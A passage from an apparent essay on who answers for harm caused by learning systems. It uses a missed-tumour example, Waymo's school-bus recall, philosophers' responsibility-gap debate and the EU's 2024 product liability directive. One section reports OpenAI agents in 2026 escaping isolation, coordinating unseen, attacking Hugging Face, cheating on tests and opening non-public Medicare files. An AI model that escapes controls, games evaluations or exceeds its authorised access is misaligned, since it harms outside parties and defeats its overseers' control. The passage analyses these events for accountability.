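Coding mistakes in the training software are harder to notice, because training may produce a fairly good program anyway. One of the machine-learning engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) described a change that swapped two variables in the code for generating extra training examples. Training accuracy was high, but a colleague caught the mistake while reading the code. The engineer thought it would have been impossible to discover after release. *Bugs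 in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) gives an example in which the developer put the wrong function in a network's last layer. Accuracy stuck near 66% until someone removed the function, but a less experienced developer might have taken 66% for the best the method could do.

The cause might instead be bad data. Suppose the company labelled a scan "healthy" if the patient had no diagnosis within a year, and some slow-growing tumours like this patient's took two years to be diagnosed. The training procedure would then have worked as designed, but taught the program that such tumours are healthy tissue. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) describes this as a new class of debugging problem, in which people learn a program from data and faults in the data become bugs in the program. The engineers could confirm this cause by correcting the labels and training again, though the new program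 might differ in other ways too.

A bad objective can cause the miss even if the code and labels are perfect. Suppose 20 of every 100 scans that look like this patient's show cancer, and the program gives all 100 the same score, s. The company's original objective, the average distance from the right answer, is then 0.2(1 − s) + 0.8s, or 0.2 + 0.6s. This is lowest when s is 0, so an ideally trained program would send all 100 patients home, including the 20 with cancer. If the company counts each missed cancer ten times, the objective becomes 2(1 − s) + 0.8s, or 2 − 1.2s. This is lowest when s is 1, so all 100 patients would come back for tests. The program would have missed this patient's cancer because the original objective gave a missed cancer no more weight than a needless biopsy.

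Finally, the miss may not come from any mistake in building the program. If only 3 in 100 scans like hers show cancer, the best score is 0 even when a missed cancer counts ten times as much as a false alarm, and no program that sees only the image could catch those cancers without calling in 97 healthy people for every 3 sick ones. Or the tumour may be visible enough that the same program trained with a different random seed would have caught it. The miss is then sub-optimal behaviour, meaning that a better decision was available. More training examples would probably make such misses rarer, and engineers call those that remain residual error.

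Investigators can conclude that an error was residual only by ruling out the other explanations, which gives the company a reason to stop looking early. A company that examines one missed scan for an afternoon and finds nothing has not shown that the error was residual. The hospital and the patient can hardly check, because the company has the code, the training scans and the record of what it tried.

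### A recall for the way a car drives

American road-safety law lets regulators treat bad driving by a computer as a defect in the vehicle. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. American states generally require drivers to stop while a school bus's red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing.

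Waymo described the problem in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo identified the cause in October and updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The update was meant to stop the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

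This closely resembles the telephone example. Making way for a school bus and stopping for one are both reasonable goals, and the failure appeared only after Waymo changed a third component, which affected how the two goals combined.

It is less clear how much of the behaviour was learned. The filing does not identify the prediction method as a trained model, though it probably was one. Waymo (2024) had already announced that it used machine learning throughout its driving software, including to predict what other road users will do. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that the company's newer design also uses AI for such predictions. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, lists them among the outputs of the company's main model, alongside driving actions. These sources do not establish exactly what was running in the recalled cars. The priority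 given to buses looks more like a decision by engineers, so a learned prediction probably set off a designed response.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the "failure mechanism(s)" and "failure mode(s)" behind the driving, as it might for a broken brake hose, and for a brief explanation of the system's decision-making for each possible traffic violation. NHTSA did not need to know whether people wrote the behaviour or a model learned it, and none of its twelve requests covers this. It also did not need the producer's specification, because traffic law already states how a car must treat a school bus. Waymo's filing estimates that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, although most of them may never have passed a bus illegally, so the defect was a tendency of the software, whether or not a given car had made the mistake.

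NHTSA has handled other driving behaviour in the same way. Its *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) acknowledges a recall of up to 3,871 Waymo vehicles.

It is still unclear whether Waymo has stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by the middle of January 2026, the latest only days earlier. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school-bus hours, but Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* reports that the company declined. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA later opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents under review had happened after the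 update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

These later incidents do not prove that the old fault came back. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a case on 12 January in which the Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five cars with human drivers. A person had made the decisive mistake, although to a bystander it looked like the failure that Waymo had recalled its software to fix. Recognising the signals may also have been a problem, since Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught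 illegally passing school buses*) that it was collecting data with the district on the buses' light patterns.

### The verdict, line by line

The table compares an ordinary bug with a learned error that occurs even though the code, data and objective are sound. A missed tumour caused by reversed brightness belongs in the ordinary bug column.

| | Ordinary bug | Learned error | Is the difference real? |
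|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of correctness | A specification, often incomplete, that each output meets or fails | Case-by-case judgement of outputs, plus an expected error rate for the whole system | Partly |
| Expected or not | Producers expect some bugs but rarely know how often they will cause failures | The producer can measure the rate in advance on cases like its test set | Yes, but it weakens the producer's excuse |
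| Where the fault lies | In particular code, or in how parts work together | Spread across the weights, with no single mistake behind it | Yes |
| How people repair it | They change the code | They retrain the system, restrict its use or add safeguards | Partly |
| Whether they can verify the repair | They can repeat the failure, read the change and sometimes prove it correct | They can repeat the failure, then estimate the new error rate | Yes, and it matters most |

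Learning changes the standard of correctness less than it first appears to. School-bus laws apply equally to trained and hand-coded driving software. But one wrong output from a learning system doesn't prove that the system is faulty, so showing a fault requires a pattern of errors, such as 12 missed cancers when the company promised there would be only 6.

Comparing what the two producers could expect counts against Matthias's view. AECL had no useful estimate of how often its software would overdose a patient, whereas the lung company knows roughly how many tumours its program will miss. A producer that has measured an error rate can hardly call the errors a surprise, even if it could not have predicted which patients they would affect. The lung company's ignorance is more like AECL's when its program meets a kind of scan that the company never tested.

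Unlike an ordinary bug, a learning system's error may have no identifiable location, but this isn't true of every error. When someone wrote faulty code, chose the wrong labels or set the wrong objective, an investigator can look for the error there. Investigators can sometimes also trace a problem to something inside a trained network, as when OpenAI's researchers linked broad misalignment to a particular pattern in a model. Residual error has no faulty line of code and no person who wrote it, so Matthias's contrast holds there.

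Producers can contain errors that they cannot remove, even when a fault is spread across millions of weights. A hardware interlock on the Therac-25 would have stopped overdoses from faults that nobody had found. When some Waymo cars risked driving into standing water on fast roads, the company tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). Kästner and colleagues recommend designing in advance for conflicts between components. For example, if several components of a car suggest different speeds, the system can always pick the lowest. Such safeguards work for learned and hand-written components alike.

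The two differ most in how a fix can be verified. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), published the day before the company filed the school-bus recall, describes its goal as AI whose safety is "proven, not just promised". For a trained system, proof in practice usually means statistics. AECL's engineers could repeat the fast typing from Tyler, read the lines they had changed and work out what would now happen. The lung company can run the patient's scan through its retrained program and see a high score, but that tells it little about other patients. Suppose retraining really has cut missed cancers from 6 in 100 to 5. The company's test set contains 500 cancers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level, it would need about 8,000 for each program, or fewer if both programs were tested on the same scans.

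## Is the producer to blame for releasing a system whose errors it could not foresee one by one?

The lung company knew roughly how many cancers its program would miss, but not which patients would have them. Matthias thinks this ignorance clears the company of blame. Most of his critics reply that the company knew enough to be blamed, because it chose to sell the program knowing what kind of harm would follow.

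### What Matthias grants in his notes

Matthias anticipated part of this reply in his footnotes. He concedes that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling without a proper warning, but adds in a note that there may have been no safe system to sell instead. In a note on the biopsy system, he suggests that society as a whole decides to use a risky technology because people expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. In another note, he says a producer can predict only statistically how a machine's surroundings will affect it. For example, 97% of lifts might work within 1% of their best possible performance. He thinks such statistics don't help to settle who is responsible because they don't guarantee that the machine won't err.

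The 97% figure is useless here because it is based on the average wait. Suppose the best possible average is 40 seconds. One half-hour wait adds 1,800 seconds to the total, but over 10,000 rides that raises the average by less than 0.2 seconds, or under half of 1%. A lift system could therefore strand someone once in every 10,000 rides and still count among the 97%. In a tower with 10,000 rides a day, that would happen daily. It would be very useful for the manufacturer to count waits of more than ten minutes instead.

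Blame also does not usually require that harm was certain. A man who drives home drunk may not hit anyone, but we blame him because he made it much more likely that he would.

Society's acceptance of a type of technology also doesn't settle whether one company's version of it was fit to sell. Most societies have decided to tolerate cars, but people still blame a company that sells cars with bad brakes. The patient, who had no part in choosing the program, can fairly ask the company whether its program was fit to sell.

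### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires a person to foresee exactly the kind of event that happened or only something more general. Lauwaert and Oimann defend the looser requirement with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure and did not know that one was coming. But he knew that he might have one, was able to weigh that risk against his wish to drive, and drove anyway. They conclude that he is responsible for the injury.

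They think the same of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and of someone who uses a self-driving car. Neither can know when or where an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar, and any user should have considered them. Anyone who still sees a responsibility gap, they say, must either show what is wrong with our ordinary practice of blaming people who take risks or point to a relevant difference with machines.

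But every driver knows that driving can injure a cyclist, so this knowledge can't be all that sets the man with epilepsy apart. The size of the risk matters too, and so does his reason for taking it. If he has about one seizure a month, at random times, and drives for an hour a day, he will have a seizure at the wheel roughly every two years on average. Someone whose last seizure was fifteen years ago takes a far smaller risk, and we would not blame him in the same way. Lauwaert and Oimann say that whoever takes a risk is responsible for it. If "responsible" means blameworthy, that holds only for risks that were unreasonable to take.

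Lauwaert and Oimann also compare the user of an autonomous weapon to an officer who arms a child soldier, who then kills civilians. Sparrow used child soldiers to show how there can be harm that no one is responsible for, but Lauwaert and Oimann expect most people to blame the officer. They are probably right, but giving a child a gun and sending him to war is wrong even if he never fires it, so the example can't show that taking a risk is enough for blame.

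Their argument concerns users more than producers. They call the user the most obvious culprit, and one culprit is enough to refute the claim that nobody is responsible. If the hospital were to blame for the late diagnosis, their case would hold even if the company were blameless. The argument also applies to the company, which has seen every test result, while the hospital has perhaps seen one summary figure. They accept that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could or should have foreseen the harm.

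### The drug maker

Drug companies have long sold products that they know will hurt some of their customers. Suppose a company tests a new painkiller and finds that it causes a serious stomach bleed in 1 patient in 1,000, but can't tell which patients will bleed. If one of them complained, the company could defend itself by showing that it had measured the rate, printed it on the leaflet and recommended the drug only to people for whom the relief was worth the risk. It would not be enough to say that it could not have known she would be the one. If the company had hidden the rate, we would blame it for her bleed.

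The comparison counts against Matthias, because not knowing which patient would be harmed makes no difference to blame in either version. It also counts against the view that foreseeing a rate of harm is enough for blame, since the honest company foresaw the bleeds as clearly as the dishonest one and is not to blame.

The lung company's warning to the hospital does less to justify its conduct than the honest drug company's warning to patients, who can refuse the drug. A patient who takes a painkiller can read the leaflet and talk to her doctor, and she gets pain relief in return for the risk. The patient with the missed tumour may not have known that a program read her scan, and the hospital accepted the risk on her behalf, partly to save the cost of a second reader.

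Drug makers also cannot find every side effect through testing. If a side effect strikes 1 patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients will show no case of it about three times in four. Regulators therefore generally require drug companies to keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. Such reporting works better for bleeding than for missed tumours. Someone with a bleeding stomach goes to hospital that day, and a doctor asks what she has been taking. A missed tumour may come to light a year later, when nobody thinks of the program. The lung company will hear about its program's failures slowly and incompletely, so it has reason to look harder for them before release.

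### Designers who let the machine change itself

One possible objection to the comparison with drugs is that some systems go on learning after release, whereas a pill stays the same. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, asked whether a program that rewrites itself can become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They were replying to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who had argued that computers are or may soon be moral agents.

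Grodzinsky and her co-authors describe a program as controlled by a table, which may be fixed, partly changeable or fully changeable. A user who watches only the behaviour may be unable to tell a program with a fixed table from a being that makes up its own mind. The designer can see the table, so in their view she is fully responsible for what the program does. Even if the program can rewrite the whole table, and learns and has intentions in the sense that Floridi and Sanders require, they conclude that the designer "retains strong moral responsibility".

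The lung program's weights are a fixed table, but its designer can learn very little by looking at millions of numbers. The argument works better for the lift, because its designer chose which parts of its table could change and within what limits.

### A gap that people would have chosen

Matthias remarks that there may be no safe alternative to sell, which makes the producer's decision look forced. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, denies that it is. She thinks Matthias and Sparrow imagine technology developing along a single track, with each step leading to the next until machines arrive that nobody can understand. Historians and sociologists of technology have found that researchers, funders, regulators, journalists and the public all push technology in different directions. What is technically possible in ten years depends partly on what people pay for now.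 She concludes that whether there is ever a responsibility gap "depends on human choices not technological complexity".

On her account, people would have to make two wrong choices: to use machines they could neither understand nor control, and to accept that nobody answers for what those machines do. They could make the first choice without the second. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (*Technology and Society*, 2017), by a team funded by the American National Science Foundation, makes a similar argument and adds that people will understand such machines at some level, even if they can't fully predict them. It therefore treats the important question as whether the machines are safe and reliable enough for the job, and says that people will decide this.

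This is a good answer to the claim that we have no choice, but it doesn't yet show that blaming the producer would be fair. Johnson argues that communities create arrangements for holding people to account, and that we have good reason to keep holding developers to account because it presses them to make safe products. But blaming developers who did nothing wrong could also press them to do so, and Matthias's complaint is that such blame would be unjust. Many people's choices can also add up to a bad arrangement even if none of them did anything blameworthy. Johnson's argument shows that we should look for fault in the decision to release the system, but whether there was any depends on the details of that decision.

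### Four gaps

The decision may also cause harm unrelated to blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The table applies all four to the lung case.

| Gap | What is missing | In the lung case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom it is fair to blame | The company and the hospital both have good excuses |
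| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The doctor cannot tell the patient why her scan scored low |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A public health service cannot say how a private company's program sorts patients |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and their ability and will to do it | The engineers think that looking for weak spots is somebody else's job |

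They argue that the first gap is older than learning machines. Large organisations already caused harm that nobody was individually to blame for, and learning systems add unpredictability and opacity to the problem. They worry that if more people can legitimately escape blame, fewer will work hard to prevent harm.

The last gap can lead to the first, the gap in blame. Engineers who never thought it their job to look for weak spots will not know of any, and after an accident they can truthfully say that they did not foresee the failure. But they, or the managers who divided up the work, are then to blame for not knowing. An apparent gap in blame may therefore be evidence of a failure of care.

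### Königs's challenge

In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs asked why responsibility gaps are supposed to be a problem. He thinks critics of autonomous machines have to explain why a machine's autonomy should cancel anyone's responsibility, and why it would matter if it did. In his view, a producer whose negligent, reckless or malicious behaviour led to the harm is clearly blameworthy, however independently the machine acted. Gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, so producers would still have an incentive to be careful.

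Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This settles little, because the disagreement then depends on what the word "gap" includes. Matthias himself accepts that nobody is responsible for the Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm, and he doesn't regard that as a threat to morality.

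Champagne's other, more substantial objection is that Königs has not taken autonomy seriously. If a machine makes its own decisions, its programmers "had no say" in any particular one, and even the most conscientious company could not control the machine after releasing it. It would then be wrong to blame the harm on the company's carelessness. Champagne applies this only to autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he says that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. By that standard, no existing product creates the gap. Yet he also uses Matthias's lifts as a real example. A controller that adjusts where a lift parks has nothing like free will, and neither does the lung program, whose score follows from the scan and from weights that the company fixed.

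He adds that we normally have evidence of a manufacturer's negligence only when its product malfunctions and does harm, and that without a link to the manufacturer the accusation fails. But an inspector who found that a company had never tested its program on real scans could call the company negligent before anyone was hurt.

Champagne offers a comparison that works better for his opponents. In the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, a revolver fires bullets that are tiny cartoon cowboys. He asks whether we would give police officers guns whose bullets might pick their own direction. Clearly we would not, and if somebody did and a bystander died, we would blame whoever handed out the guns. Champagne accepts part of this, since he says we can refuse to release such machines or demand that the people who release them answer for it.

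### Blame for the risk and blame for the miss

Someone who defends Matthias can still make a narrower claim. The critics have shown that a company may be to blame for releasing its program, but the patient's complaint is about her scan, and the company made no decision about that. It made one decision, long before she arrived, that covered everyone the program would ever examine. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, partly agree. They deny that there are responsibility gaps, but they describe any blame for such harm as indirect. In their view, it falls on designers, manufacturers or regulators for allowing a machine to carry more risk than is morally acceptable.

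Indirect blame might be lighter. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a soldier who orders a drone to fire at a man it has wrongly identified as a terror suspect. They expect most people to consider the soldier less responsible than if he had shot the man with a pistol. But in their example a manufacturing error caused the mistake, so the manufacturer may bear some of the blame that the soldier does not.

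Blame for taking a risk might also be the same whatever happens. Imagine two companies that skip the same test and sell identical programs for reading lung scans. A hidden weakness affects 1 patient in 10,000, and each company sells to one hospital, which scans 10,000 people. Each hospital has about a 37% chance of having no such patient. Suppose one hospital has none and the other has one, who dies. The companies behaved identically, so if we blame them only for the risk, we must blame them equally. A defender of Matthias will say that nobody is then to blame for the death itself, and that this is the gap he meant.

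Philosophers call this puzzle moral luck, and the law in many places takes the outcome into account. In England and Wales the maximum sentence for dangerous driving is two years in prison, or life if the driver kills someone. To keep both intuitions, Michael Zimmerman has suggested that two people who take the same risk are equally blameworthy, but the unlucky one is to blame for more things. On this view the patient's family can blame the second company for her death without thinking it a worse company than the first.

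A producer that sells widely can appeal to luck much less than a drunk driver, who may well get home without hurting anyone. A company whose program scans a million people can expect the same weakness to affect about 100 of them. Which people it affects is a matter of luck, but the chance that it affects nobody is practically zero.

A producer can be nearly certain that its system will cause harm and still not be to blame, as the honest drug company shows. Blame depends on what the program replaced. If the program screens a million people and 50,000 have cancer, it finds 47,000 of them. In a district where nobody would otherwise have read the scans, that is 47,000 early diagnoses, and the company can justify the 3,000 misses. In a city hospital whose doctors would have found 48,500, the same program causes 1,500 more late diagnoses, and the company and the hospital need some other reason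 for using it.

The company in the first district justifies its decision by saying that it knew the program would miss tumours and was right to go ahead. Matthias instead excuses his producer on the grounds that it could not have known. A company that has measured its error rate can honestly use only the first defence. It may then be blameless, but not because learning is unpredictable.

To judge such justifications, we need some idea of how much risk is acceptable. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, propose that failures should be as rare as is technologically feasible and that the risk to each person should be as small as possible. If a machine meets that standard, an accident may be nobody's fault, as when a well-built bridge collapses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have agreed what reasonable care means for bridges,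 but not what it means for learning systems. The objection is fair for hard cases, but in many others it is clear what reasonable care requires.

### The same missed tumour, three companies

Suppose the patient has a pacemaker, and the program misses half of all tumours in people with pacemakers because its training data included few such people. Her scan gets the same low score in each of the following versions, which differ only in what the company did.

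In the first version, engineers found the weakness before release, and a manager left it out of the manual so as not to worry buyers. The company is plainly to blame for what happened to her, and not just for creating a general risk, because if it had warned the hospital, a doctor would have read the scans of people with pacemakers, including hers. It makes no difference that the program learned its behaviour. Even Matthias could accept this verdict, since his note about selling without a proper warning covers the case.

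In the second version, nobody at the company knew. The test set contained 500 cancers, 24 of them in people with pacemakers, and the program missed 12 of those 24. It missed only 18 of the other 476, so the overall miss rate was still 6 in 100. The company had recorded who had a pacemaker, but nobody sorted the results that way, which would have taken an engineer an afternoon. The company's ignorance resembles that of the man who threw away the staff booklet unread and then started the treadmill. We might blame this company less than the first because it deceived nobody, but it can't plead that the harm was unforeseeable. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, list failures of testing and failures of warning as separate kinds of fault, which matches the difference between these two companies.

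For the third version, suppose that the patient has a new model of pacemaker, which went on sale after the company had fixed the system's weights, and that no scan showing one existed when the company ran its tests. The company could not have foreseen this specific failure, but it could easily have foreseen the general problem that patients would have new devices, and it might have added a check that sends unfamiliar-looking scans to a doctor. If it did, and the check missed this scan, it is hard to see what else we could ask of the company before release. What a blameless producer still owes the patient is a separate question.

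Cases between the second and third versions are the difficult ones. A company could in principle find a weakness that affects 1 scan in 100,000 by testing 300,000 scans. When people say that nobody could have found a fault, they usually mean that nobody could reasonably have been expected to pay to find it. How much a company should pay depends on how bad the harm would be and how many people it would reach, so a company that plans to scan ten million people should look harder than one that plans to scan ten thousand.

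### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in a test of their computer security skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

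OpenAI both produced and operated these agents, so there was no customer to whom it could have transferred control through a manual. Matthias describes agents that their producer can no longer observe once they are at work in the world, but these agents were taking part in a test.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It then moved to contain them. By this account, OpenAI did not knowingly let the attack continue. It could still be blamed for taking a week after the attack ended to discover its agents' part, since an operator running so many capable agents could be expected to notice sooner.

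Before July, OpenAI could foresee that its agents might do damage if they escaped their controls, and that they might break rules to do well on a test. In February it had treated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in computer security, as a precaution, and in June METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tests. But METR's findings did not predict that hundreds of agents would join in attacking an outside company. Whether OpenAI met the knowledge condition therefore depends, as it did for the lung company, on how specifically we describe the harm. OpenAI comes close to meeting the condition on the looser view of foresight, but probably does not meet it on the stricter one.

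Also in June, one of OpenAI's agents opened non-public files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. If OpenAI learned of this before 11 July, it already knew that an agent had entered an outside system without permission, and continuing without stronger barriers would be hard to defend. If it learned only later, the question is whether it was checking what its agents did.

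Nobody could have approved 70,000 messages one at a time. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that agents in general cannot be overseen this way. Their example is a researcher whose AI secretary handles dozens of emails an hour. If she checks every reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she only looks at totals, she will notice a harmful pattern too late. They think she must set rules, limits and conditions for stopping to ask her in advance, then revise them after inspecting what the agent did. When something goes wrong, they look for the fault in how she specified the limits, how the system translated them, whether it complied and how well she inspected the results. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were meant to be isolated, but that limit failed and the company was slow to notice.

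OpenAI admitted that its agents had probably carried out the attack and published a technical account. In Duff's terms, the company answered for the attack without admitting fault, and people can now judge whether its answer clears it. It paused some training for two weeks in August. According to the company's own account, reported by the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its network access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Contacting a chatbot is far less serious than attacking a company, and even a careful producer's barriers can fail. But after July, OpenAI could no longer say that it had not expected its agents to get round restrictions, so it had to meet a higher standard of care.

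Later that month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. Like the first lung company, OpenAI found a kind of failure before release, but according to this report it withheld the product, whereas the lung company kept quiet. The decision also weakens Matthias's suggestion that a producer may have no safe alternative, since OpenAI was able to choose not to release the model. If OpenAI later releases the model and it oversteps its instructions in a customer's systems, the company may not have known which customer would be affected, but it will have known since September 2026 what to test for.

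## What does a producer owe when it took due care and harm still came?

The third lung company took every reasonable precaution before release, and its program still missed a tumour in a patient with a new model of pacemaker. Suppose the company was just as careful afterwards, telling the hospital which implants its test scans had included and following up a sample of patients with low scores every month to look for missed cancers. The patient still lost a year of treatment before anyone noticed the problem. The company didn't take an unreasonable risk, but it may still owe her something.

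### The benefit and the burden

Marino and Tamburrini argue that when lawyers cannot trace a harm to anyone's blameworthy conduct, they have long asked instead what damage may occur, whether society can bear it, and how to share out the compensation. For makers of goods, Marino and Tamburrini rely on the Latin maxim *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, which means that whoever takes the benefits of an activity should also bear its burdens. On this view, the profit a producer expects is reason enough to make it pay for harm to its workers, its customers or society at large.

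Marino and Tamburrini also compare producers to parents and pet owners, but parents are a poor model for a company that took due care. In their account, parents are responsible for damage when they have failed to give a child adequate education, care and supervision, which is a kind of fault. A dog owner who must pay for a bite however well she trained the dog is a closer match.

The maxim also applies to others besides the company. The hospital benefits because it saves the cost of a second reader, and so do the patients whose tumours the program finds. If the company had to pay €100,000 for every missed cancer, and the program missed 3,000 cancers in a million scans, the company would owe €300 million, or €300 a scan. In most countries a careful radiologist who misses a tumour pays nothing, so this rule could make the program too expensive for the district where nobody else would have read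 the scans. Defenders of the maxim need some limit on which misses the company pays for.

A more basic objection is that compensation is different from blame. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that strict liability, a legal duty to pay for harm regardless of fault, "simply solves the wrong problem". It sets blame aside, so we cannot tell from an order to pay how to regard the company or how its engineers should behave towards the patient. It also has no equivalent for praise, so it cannot explain why developers deserve credit when their systems do good.

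This is right about blame, and Marino and Tamburrini could accept it. The maxim is still a reasonable reply to Matthias's claim about liability, because it gives a reason to make the producer pay that does not depend on control. The patient may also care more about paying for her treatment than about having somebody to resent.

### Apologising without being at fault

Goetze's own answer starts from an example in which a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Although the parents did not pour the gravy, we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, much as we would expect of a tipsy adult who had knocked it over. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents.

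Goetze calls the parents' relation to their child's behaviour moral entanglement. It arises when nobody can say exactly where a person's agency ends and someone or something else's begins. It can also connect people to their own past. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child who dashes into the road. We don't blame him, but we expect him to wish it had gone differently and to want to help.

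Goetze thinks developers are entangled with learning systems in two ways. They choose the data and the objective and judge when training has succeeded, so their intentions help shape behaviour they never wrote out. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate harm and correct it. When a system hurts someone, they should therefore do much of what a blameworthy person would do: apologise, explain, offer compensation and change the system. They may not be to blame for the harm, but in some cases refusing to respond would be a further wrong.

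On this account, the lung company owes the patient some things that an insurer can't supply. I think that is correct, but Goetze's explanation has an odd result. Strong entanglement creates an obligation, while weak entanglement gives only a reason, and the strength of the entanglement depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who took the job to pay her rent would then owe the patient less than a colleague who did the same work and loved it. It would be better to base the duty on what each of them contributed and can now do about the harm.

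Goetze adds in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, that developers should be available to explain a system's decisions, and should replace the system if those decisions can't be explained. The lung company cannot fully explain the low score. If it followed this advice, it would have to withdraw the program everywhere, including from the district where it finds 47,000 cancers that nobody else would have looked for. The company could instead explain what it tested, how it checked for unfamiliar scans and why this scan passed that check.

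### Volunteering for responsibility

Some philosophers think a person can close the gap by choosing to. Writing about war in 2015, Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that somebody of sufficiently high standing could accept blame in advance for whatever a machine went on to do, in exchange for the prestige of the office. In 2022 Maximilian Kiener rejected advance acceptance of blame and proposed that somebody could make herself answerable afterwards simply by declaring it, much as people give permission by saying so.

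But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If a student confesses to a theft her roommate committed, the school may punish her, but anyone who learned the truth would think the school had punished the wrong person. An executive who agrees in advance to take the blame for all the lung program's errors is in a similar position.

A company can also refuse to volunteer, or get a junior employee to sign. Champagne thinks companies must be pressed before release, because afterwards developers can point out that nothing links them to the machine's particular decision. He expects companies to put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences for whatever happens. But if nobody may release a system without accepting those consequences, the proposal differs little from strict liability.

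Kiener's version is easier to defend, because someone can answer for a harm without being guilty of it. But if Duff is right that people must account even for purely accidental harm they do, the company owed the patient an explanation whether or not anybody volunteered one.

### Danaher's tragic choices

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are worth having. People sometimes face choices in which every option sacrifices something morally important, such as which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care. They can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. Each response has drawbacks. Danaher thinks handing the choice to a machine could spare one person the burden without putting it on another, provided we accept that nobody is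 to blame.

But people still make the tragic choice, earlier and further from the bedside. The lung company made one when it decided that a missed cancer should count as much as ten false alarms. A hospital that lets a program allocate beds has accepted somebody's ranking of patients. The doctor is spared the choice, but the family of the patient who lost the bed has one person fewer to question. Danaher's argument works best where people have debated the ranking openly and no ranking could be fair to everyone. It does not help with the pacemaker patient, because nobody was choosing between her and someone else.

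### Strict liability for software in the European Union

The European Union has written an answer like Marino and Tamburrini's into law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless.

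The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products released on 9 December under neither set of rules. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

Article 4 lists software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), this includes software used over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Software that a business gives away is also covered, but open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity is not.

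The table shows how some of the lung company's likely arguments would fare against the patient.

| The company's argument | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| We took every reasonable care | No defence, because the patient need not prove fault |
| The hospital chose to do without a second reader | The company's liability to the patient stays the same (Article 13) |
| The hospital accepted the risk in its contract | The contract cannot limit the patient's claim (Article 15) |
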